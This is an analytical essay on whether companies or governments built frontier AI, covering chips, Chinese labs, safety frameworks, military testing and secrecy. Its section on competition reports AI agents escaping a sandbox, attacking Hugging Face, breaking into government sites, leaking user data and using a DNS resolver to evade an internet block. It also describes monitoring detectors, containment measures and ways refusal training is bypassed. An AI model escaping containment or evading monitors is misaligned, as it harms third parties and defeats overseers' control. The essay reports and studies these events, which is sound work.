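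Government orders let manufacturers learn how to make the circuits cheaply, and the low price attracted computer makers and other civilian buyers. These buyers soon bought more than the government did, and manufacturers designed circuits for them. By 1980 the Pentagon worried that its weapons contained older chips than civilian products did, so it began a program to catch up, which cost about $1 billion over ten years. Military buyers now account for only 1 or 2 percent of chip sales.

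The history of chips supports the claim that companies have a lasting advantage. If DARPA had trained something like GPT-3 in 2018, it would probably have had a few years' lead, but companies would have passed it once they saw what the model could do. Defense money can still speed up a technology in those early years, since civilian chips would probably have come later without the missile orders.

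Language models never went through a stage when only the military could afford them. A company could rent enough chips to train GPT-3 for a few million dollars, and customers could try the model over the internet for very little. The Pentagon had no expensive early product to buy, so it never had the chance to shape the industry as its main customer.

### China's companies

China provides a test of these explanations in a different political system. The Chinese state directs technology much more strongly than the American government does, and its 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Yet China's best-known models also came from companies.

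Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded. High-Flyer used machine learning to trade shares and had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. High-Flyer paid for the models that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. Liang said in a 2024 interview that money had never been a problem, but the lack of advanced chips was.

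Alibaba's Qwen models come from its cloud computing division. Alibaba grew through online shopping and with capital from foreign investors, including SoftBank and Yahoo. In February 2025 it promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years.

The state helped both companies indirectly, through universities, research tax breaks, electricity supply and support for data centers, but it did not direct either toward large language models. In 2017 the science ministry gave Alibaba a role in the national AI plan, but that role was managing city traffic and services. A few years later, regulators stopped the stock market launch of Alibaba's financial affiliate and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power.

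The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute, did try scaling early. The science ministry and the city government had helped set it up in 2018, and in June 2021 it announced WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion weights. That was ten times as many as GPT-3 had, although WuDao 2.0 used only some of them at a time. The academy had public money, computers and researchers who believed in scaling, but it did not keep its lead. Several of its researchers later worked at start-ups, including Zhipu, which went on to take investment from the funds of several city governments. Public money therefore reached some Chinese labs more directly than it reached DeepSeek.

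WuDao is evidence against the idea that disbelief alone kept governments out. It also suggests that a public institute struggles to keep up after its first large model, as one would expect if markets matter. DeepSeek fits poorly with a strong version of the market explanation, because it had few paying customers when it trained its breakthrough models. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind.

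But followers need less money than leaders. DeepSeek could use chips that a commercial industry had developed and methods that Google and others had published. The Chinese military also acquires models from civilian companies, so it is no further along than the Pentagon in building its own.

### The argument that public money made private success possible

The economist Mariana Mazzucato would object to contrasting government with companies. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she argues that governments paid for the riskiest early stages of many technologies, before private investors would fund them. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which combined the internet, GPS, touchscreens and Siri, all developed with public money. In her account, companies then collected the profits, and taxpayers got little return for carrying much of the risk. Vernon Ruttan's *Is War Necessary for Economic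 Growth?* (2006) makes a related case for military spending, crediting it with speeding up the development of aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space technology.

Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi reply in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that inventing a product takes more than paying for its components. No official planned the iPhone, and somebody still had to see that people would want one. They also argue that Mazzucato picks successes and gives too little weight to the money governments lost on failures and to what taxpayers would otherwise have done with their money. The fact that public money came first also does not prove that private money would not have come without it.

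Mazzucato is right about AI's early decades. It is hard to name a company that would have supported several university groups for 20 years without a product. Her argument is weaker for the steps that produced frontier models, because companies and their investors paid for those and risked their own money. Even if all of her history is correct, it shows that the government helped make frontier AI possible, not that a defense agency could have built it.

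Mazzucato proposes that the public share in the profits, for instance by holding equity. President Trump raised a version of this idea in June 2026, when he told reporters that the public could become partners in the AI revolution, which "would be a beautiful thing". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with the position of Senator Bernie Sanders, who rarely agrees with Trump.

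### Proposals for a government project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" its top recommendation. The program would race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. Despite the name, private firms would still have built the models. The commission wanted the government to sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies and to give their supplies high priority.

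*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that such a project could complete a training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. The estimate assumes three years of spending at NASA's share of the economy in the Apollo years, about 0.8 percent, which came to $244 billion a year in 2025. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent at its peak. Hardware would get 80 percent of the money. A dollar bought chips that could perform 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second, and Berg and Ho expected this to improve by 30 percent a year. The training run would use all the project's chips for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, with a less precise kind of arithmetic that doubles the speed.

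A second calculation, based on Nvidia's sales, gave 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Berg and Ho settled on an estimate of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could arrange that supply.

Their calculation also showed that private companies were already on course to spend almost as much on hardware, about $230 billion a year. Much of a national project's advantage would therefore have come from putting everyone's chips under one organization. That alone would have multiplied the largest project's compute by four or five and brought progress forward by about a year. Private spending has since grown well past the budget they based on Apollo, which weakens the financial case for a government project. They also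 warned that more money could not much shorten the time developers need for trial runs.

A different objection is that a race could be dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would see an American project of this kind as a threat and might sabotage it. Congress has not funded the program the commission proposed.

The nearest thing to such a program is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. Officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The order (Federal Register, 2025) describes training "scientific foundation models" on data from decades of federal research and using AI agents to test hypotheses. It does not propose building a general-purpose model to compete with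 Claude or GPT.

After a year, the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions and had switched on its first supercomputer, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). One project will use AI to design and license nuclear plants, and another will simulate up to a billion electric grid situations in a day.

The mission is short of money. The White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*). A Senate draft would allow at most $467.8 million for the mission, slightly less than the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run. Congress had not settled the amount by late November, and the temporary funding law expires on 11 December. Darío Gil, who leads the mission,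 said "we are limited by funding". In an interview, he also rejected reports that the department was diverting other research money to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Companies have promised the Genesis Mission $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other tools, more than the Senate would provide. The contributors include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The largest government-led AI effort thus depends on the products of commercial labs.

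### Nationalizing a lab

The government could take over a company that already has a frontier model instead of building its own. In October 2026, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* called AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". Adam Thierer disagreed with such ideas in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and pointed out that people have called for political control during every major technological revolution.

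But the government has sometimes taken control. A 1946 law made it the sole owner of the material for nuclear weapons and reactors, and private companies could not own any until 1964. The government had already paid for the factories, though, whereas to nationalize Anthropic or OpenAI it would have to compensate the owners, probably with hundreds of billions of dollars.

The government might also ruin a lab by taking it over. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former frontier lab engineer writing as jhallard imagines what could follow a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026. The government first demands access to an existing model, then to the newest one, and then to a version trained to refuse less. The staff comply, but more slowly than usual. A few senior researchers leave, and managers have to reorganize their teams. Investors worry that the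 government will seize the company's work, so the lab struggles to pay for the computing it has ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats and more classified work, which divides the staff into those with clearances and those without. In the end the government controls a lab that has fallen behind its competitors.

The scenario is invented, and jhallard admits it is simplified. It assumes researchers have somewhere better to go, which is realistic if the government takes one lab and leaves the others alone. If the government took all of them, or acted during a war, many researchers might stay. Leading physicists, including refugees from Europe, worked on the atomic bomb under strict military secrecy because they feared Germany would build one first. Without a comparable emergency, the argument seems sound, because a lab's weights and chips quickly lose their value if nobody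 there can produce the next model. At the end of October 2026, when Ackerman's article appeared, the leading American labs were still in private hands.

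## How commercial origin shaped safety practices

Because the leading labs are private companies, they have written most of their own safety rules. Some of these rules come from the founders' fears about very capable AI, and others from the needs of a company whose chatbot anyone can use. The Department of Defense has older rules, which it wrote for weapons.

### Founders, donors and customers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, which Legg in particular thought could be very dangerous. When Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014, the founders tried to keep some control over the technology. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that the two sides signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", which put any future general intelligence under an ethics board. All three founders reportedly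 sat on the board. Hodson learned of the agreement from an anonymous source, so its exact terms remain uncertain.

Google also pledged that DeepMind's AI would never serve military or weapons purposes, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* gives the wording as "military or surveillance purposes", which is broader because police and spy agencies also do surveillance. Under either wording, the promise had a weakness, because after the sale Google owned the company it had made the promise to.

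Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several researchers started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they did not want Google alone to control advanced AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter has no rule on military work, but in it the company promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

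Donors paid for some of the early safety research. Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which passed much of it on to academics, and the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

One line of this research also met a need of consumer products. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to express as a formula. A person compared about 900 pairs of short video clips and chose the better one in each. The researchers hoped this method would eventually let people convey their wishes to much more capable systems. Five years later OpenAI applied it to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The technique made models safer and also much easier to sell, which helps explain why it spread quickly.

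### How the labs' rules work

Refusal training uses the same method. A developer writes guidelines on what the model should decline to do, then has people or another model compare pairs of possible answers to many requests. It uses the comparisons to train a second network, which gives each answer a score r. The scores should satisfy

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

The probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal and 88 percent when one answer leads by two points. The developer then adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

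Refusal training produces a tendency spread through the weights, so there is no list of forbidden requests that an official could edit. The developer has to train the model further to change that tendency, and anyone else who holds the weights can do the same, often cheaply. Refusal training usually stops a plain request for nerve agent instructions, but it is weaker against someone who presents the request as fiction or splits it into harmless-looking parts. It can also block a toxicologist with a good reason to ask. Military users run into unwanted refusals too, and in 2025 Anthropic introduced models for national security customers that refuse less often when users give them classified material.

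A usage policy restricts the customer rather than the model. It is part of the contract, and the company enforces it by scanning conversations with automated classifiers and closing accounts. Managers can rewrite it in a day without retraining the model. It can cover purposes that a single request doesn't reveal, since the same route-planning code could serve a delivery firm or an army. But a company has to see what customers do to enforce its policy, and it usually can't if they have downloaded the weights or use the model on a classified network.

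Frontier safety frameworks describe how AI companies will handle dangerous abilities in their models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for these abilities, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

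In September 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework allowed the model's release but required stronger safeguards first.

These tests catch only the dangers their designers think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted, and it failed in ways the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

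Companies can revise their frameworks, but less freely than in 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models and risks that California and European Union law define, so outside authorities now have some say in what it covers.

### The military's principles and tests

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The directive does not ban such weapons, but commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most new systems before development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack.

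The department revised the directive in January 2023. The new version kept the core rule, clarified the reviews and added the department's AI principles. It lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. OpenAI's early 2026 contract with the department still cited that version.

Defense Secretary Mark Esper had adopted the AI principles in February 2020, on the advice of a board that Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. AI should be:

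- **responsible**: people remain answerable for its use
- **equitable**: the department tries to minimize unintended bias
- **traceable**: staff understand the methods and data behind it
- **reliable**: it has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses
- **governable**: people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off

Formal weapons testing has two stages. In developmental tests, engineers check whether a weapon meets its specification. In operational tests, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. By law, a major program generally cannot move to full production until an independent Pentagon office has reported on the operational tests.

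Such tests can stop a bad weapon even after the Army has committed to it. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, on which the government had spent about $1.8 billion, because tests showed it was little better than existing weapons. No lab leader has scrapped a finished frontier model on the advice of an independent tester with that kind of legal standing.

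Testing is less useful when the conditions of use change. Patriot missile batteries had been tested for years before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but they shot down two friendly aircraft there, a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three people. Patriot's software had misclassified the Tornado as a missile. A Pentagon advisory panel later noted that the system's largely automatic mode suited a heavy missile attack, but that the sky over Iraq was full of friendly planes.

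In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's testing office from 94 to 46, arguing that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed programs down. So a defense origin would not have guaranteed strict testing in the years when frontier models arrived.

### What each system would catch

Refusal training is meant to stop a private citizen who asks for help blowing up a bridge. It might get in the way of a lawful task when a military officer asks a frontier model which of several bridges to destroy to slow an enemy's advance. If the model does answer, nothing in the refusal training checks whether the answer accounts for one bridge being the only route to a hospital.

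A weapons tester would look for that kind of error, perhaps by giving the model 300 cases with known answers. If the model got all of them right, the tester could be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 percent of similar cases, because a model with a 1 percent failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

That result applies to one version of the model and one kind of question. The developer may replace that version within months, and the officer may use the same model the next day to translate a prisoner's letter or draft an order. The 2020 principles assume "well-defined uses", which a general-purpose model doesn't have. Because the officer chooses the target, the model isn't an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 and the two senior reviews don't apply.

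The labs test for misuse by unknown users, and the military tests for failure at a known task. Neither kind of testing covers well the ordinary errors a general-purpose model might make in military use.

### The labs' rules on military work

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to label vehicles, people and buildings in drone video, a problem similar to the one DARPA had given its deep learning researchers in 2009. Google supplied some of the technology and described the work as non-offensive. After the contract became public in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter that opened by stating their belief that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

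Google announced in June that it would not renew its Maven contract. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms, but allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

The protest changed Google's policy, but only for about seven years. In the meantime other labs loosened their rules:

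- **OpenAI, January 2024.** It deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy and kept one on developing weapons or harming people. It said it wanted simpler rules, and that the old wording left doubt about useful national security work. Its example was a project with DARPA to find security flaws in widely used software.
- **Meta, November 2024.** It gave US defense agencies and their contractors an exception to the military ban for its open-weight Llama models. Meta argued that the United States and its allies would be safer if American open models prevailed over China's. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama despite the ban.
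- **Google, February 2025.** It removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Its announcement cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

Hassabis, who had obtained the 2014 promise, defended Google's change. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said that "our values and our intent has not changed" and that the benefits of any use would have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm. This standard is looser than a ban because Google itself weighs the benefits against the risks.

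The appeals to democracy may well be sincere, but they also suited the companies' commercial interests. Once OpenAI and Meta had allowed military use of their models, a refusal by Google would mostly have sent the business to them.

Employees had less influence when they protested military work a second time. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter against military contracts in 2024, and that four of them complained they had received no meaningful response. According to Fortune (2026), Google agreed in spring 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and DeepMind staff in Britain began trying to form a union.

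In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alexander Turner, who was a research scientist there, describes the effort to prevent that deal. He gathered about 250 signatures for a petition and sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee military use. Senior policy staff received the proposal, but Google signed the deal without adopting it, and Turner resigned. His account is one-sided and leaves out private conversations that readers would need to check it, but it fits the outcome. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract, whereas in 2026 it would have had to turn down the Pentagon while competitors accepted, just after the government had punished Anthropic for insisting on limits.

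### Whether competition weakened safety work

Competition has sped up releases. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, recounts that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Labs had been fairly cautious until then. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Hassabis told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe.

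Competition also influenced the labs' safety frameworks. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes a clause that lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would not do this lightly and would remain more protective than that competitor. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back any model whose safeguards were not ready, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while others continued.

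The best evidence on the other side is OpenAI's conduct later that year. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of models with reduced safeguards. Thousands of its AI agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to work in, and hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (the training stage that rewards a model's successful attempts) on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

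OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company introduced at the time. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and why. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the models it covers, which is a large expense for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing.

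On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped its most capable models again, until 1 October. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) took the escape as a sign that the August measures had been insufficient.

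By November OpenAI had stricter rules. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually try to break the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

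OpenAI stopped its most valuable work twice, for about three and a half weeks in total, despite heavy competitive pressure. But both pauses came after an escape, and OpenAI had strong business reasons to act, since its agents had also broken into government websites in the United States and Australia and leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Its rivals did not join the pauses, and Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

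OpenAI's leaders also seem to regard competition as a problem. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told staff in September that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs. By December OpenAI wanted shared rules requiring every lab to show that its safeguards work before passing agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or how a lab would pass the check. The rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the proposal is not purely a sacrifice.

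Commercial success has paid for more safety work than donors or universities could have, but competition has made labs reluctant to delay a model's release unless something has already gone wrong.

### Would a defense program have been safer?

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of stricter engineering. In 1968 the Pentagon required the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or plane crash. Engineers then designed parts to meet these limits. In later bombs, one set of switches blocks the firing signal unless it receives a unique code. Other components are built to fail early in a fire, disabling the bomb before the switches can fail.

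No AI company can offer comparable numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI began asking for "safety cases", structured arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, before it continues a frontier training run. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability. Nobody can yet calculate what a frontier model will do with an overlooked network service the way engineers can calculate how a switch behaves in a fire, so a defense laboratory would have had the same difficulty.

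The nuclear record also looks worse on closer inspection. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence, and a government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The public knew about the crash, but that assessment stayed secret until 2013. Eric Schlosser, who obtained it for the book *Command and Control*, also found records of at least 700 significant accidents and incidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1968. The strict limits came only at the end of that period, after bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain and Greenland.

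OpenAI published a technical report on its September escape within five days. A classified program would probably have told Congress at most, and Hugging Face might never have learned who attacked it. Still, OpenAI decides what it discloses. It acknowledged dozens of other incidents only after the Hugging Face attack. In September, the outside research firm Transluce reported signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange, which OpenAI had not mentioned.

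## What the companies keep secret and what governments keep secret

Commercial labs mostly keep trade secrets rather than classified information. OpenAI could decide what to tell the public about its escaped agents because the information belonged to the company. At a weapons laboratory, classification rules would have determined much of what the lab could disclose.

### Trade secrets and classified information

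A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide. At an AI company, it might be a training method, a dataset or the weights of a model. The steps include confidentiality agreements, passwords and limits on which employees can see what. The owner doesn't have to register the secret and can publish it at any time.

If someone steals a trade secret, the owner can sue and the government can prosecute. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, left with over 500 documents about the company's chip designs (Thiergart 2025, in the talk *Security*). A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. But the law doesn't protect against a competitor who makes the same discovery independently or works it out by studying the product.

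Classified information is secret because an official has decided that its disclosure could harm national security. Under a 2009 presidential order, the official labels it Confidential if they would expect disclosure to cause "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". Reading it requires a clearance and a work-related reason. Someone who leaks it can go to prison, even if their employer wanted it published.

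The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or paid someone to produce. An official therefore cannot classify a training method that Google developed with its own money, however useful it would be to an enemy. The government can require an inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret, but a lab can avoid this by not applying.

### The Atomic Energy Act

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. This information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it, until the government releases it, so no official has to classify it. Lawyers call it "born secret". In principle, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would be holding secret information, and could face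 life in prison for passing it on with the intent to injure the United States.

The government tested the rule in 1979, when *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article in March. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional for ideas that private citizens develop.

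AI has no equivalent. If an Anthropic researcher finds a way to make models much better at hacking, the result is a trade secret, and Anthropic is free to publish it the next day. Export rules can restrict sending technology abroad or showing it to foreigners, but they generally exempt published information.

A born-secret rule would also fit AI badly. Nuclear bomb designs have few civilian uses, whereas a more efficient training method improves both a customer service chatbot and a cyberweapon. In 1946, the government already held nearly all the American nuclear information it wanted to protect, because it had paid for the work.

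### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

For most of the 2010s, AI companies published their important methods, as Google did with the transformer. This helped them recruit researchers who wanted academic credit. OpenAI warned in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published, and in February 2019 it withheld the full GPT-2 model, citing possible misuse.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI held back the full version "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", including mass-produced disinformation, but published a paper and a version 8 percent of the full size. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI changed its plan in May to a "staged release" of steadily larger versions, while selected research institutions studied the full one. It next released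 a version about a quarter of the full size, then one about half the full size in August, and the complete model in November.

OpenAI's August report on the experiment found no malicious uses of the versions then available, though the text they generated could be as credible as *New York Times* articles. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, the report also found that five other groups had replicated the complete model. By November, other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* presented the final release mainly as a test case for future ones.

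OpenAI probably withheld GPT-2 mainly for safety, since it had no product to protect and had described the design well enough for others to copy. The announcement did bring OpenAI a lot of attention a month before it set up a for-profit arm, and the digital rights group EFF criticized it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Still, others took the concern seriously. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute that held back the large versions of a similar model.

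OpenAI still published GPT-3's size and design, but it kept the weights secret and sold access to the model. Selling access brought in revenue and let the company cut off abusive users.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It gave competition and safety as the reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the time being, and that safety would matter more later.

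The GPT-4 Technical Report openly cites competition as well as safety as a reason for withholding the model's size, training method and training data. Knowing how many weights GPT-4 has would hardly help a criminal, but it would help a competitor estimate what the model costs to run. Hiding the training method may slow down less careful developers, which is a safety benefit, but a company that cared only about its lead would do the same. Details of the training data could also help copyright owners who want to sue.

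OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's dangers and its efforts to reduce them. The leading labs still tend to disclose more about safety than about how they build their models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, graded nine companies, gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−. DeepSeek and Mistral, which let anyone download many of their models, received a D−.

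*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found companies most secretive about training data, training compute and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of this fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers raised their standards in 2025 and added four companies, two of which scored only 14, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

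### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, from general release. It gave the model only to selected organizations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI likewise limited GPT-5.4 Cyber and GPT-5.5 Cyber to vetted defenders.

The safety reason was stronger than it had been for GPT-2, because there was already evidence of the danger. Epoch AI's outside review found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, although the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The restriction also reduced Anthropic's sales. Dean Ball, quoted by Willison, points out that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve models to 100 companies.

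Anthropic also stood to gain from the restriction, which advertised the model's power and made it harder for competitors to copy, since they could not query it. In June, however, Anthropic added safeguards and released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, which suggests that these were not its main reasons.

By then the company no longer had sole control over who could use its models. The White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give more organizations access to Mythos, according to Westword. Later in June the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied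 that other available models carried the same risk.

According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the government had used export controls to restrict the models, and it let them return after working with Anthropic on their security. For a few weeks, access to a commercial product had depended on nationality, much as access to classified information does, even though there was no AI version of the Atomic Energy Act.

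### What secrecy cost in cryptography

A government agency discovered public-key cryptography first and classified it. The history of that technology is therefore a partial test of whether AI would have advanced as quickly if defense agencies had developed it in secret.

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Around 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, realized that this might be unnecessary. Clifford Cocks, a colleague, found a practical method in 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product n, along with a number e. Anyone can then encrypt a message m, written as a number, by calculating

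c = m^e mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The receiver knows the two primes and can use them to calculate another number, d, that reverses the operation:

m = c^d mod n

With the primes 3 and 11, n is 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 work. The message 4 is encrypted as 31, the remainder when 4³ = 64 is divided by 33. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. An eavesdropper would have to factor n to find d. This is easy for 33, but no publicly known method can do it in a reasonable time on ordinary computers when n has many hundreds of digits.

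GCHQ kept the method secret and made little use of it, partly because the computers of the time were too slow. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea in 1976. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found the method described above, which includes Cocks's version as a special case and later protected payments on the web. GCHQ revealed that it had been first only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

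The public got the discovery about four years later than it could have. Britain lost the credit and any chance to build an industry on it, and GCHQ's mathematicians worked without outsiders' criticism and ideas. Diffie and Hellman, for example, also proposed digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, an idea GCHQ seems to have missed.

Around 1974, IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Academics did not publish it until about 1990.

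Cocks's story suggests that a short idea will not stay exclusive for long when capable outsiders are working on the same problem. The same applies to much of AI. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that someone could give away an idea as valuable as the transformer in a casual conversation. It predicts that some methods will give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

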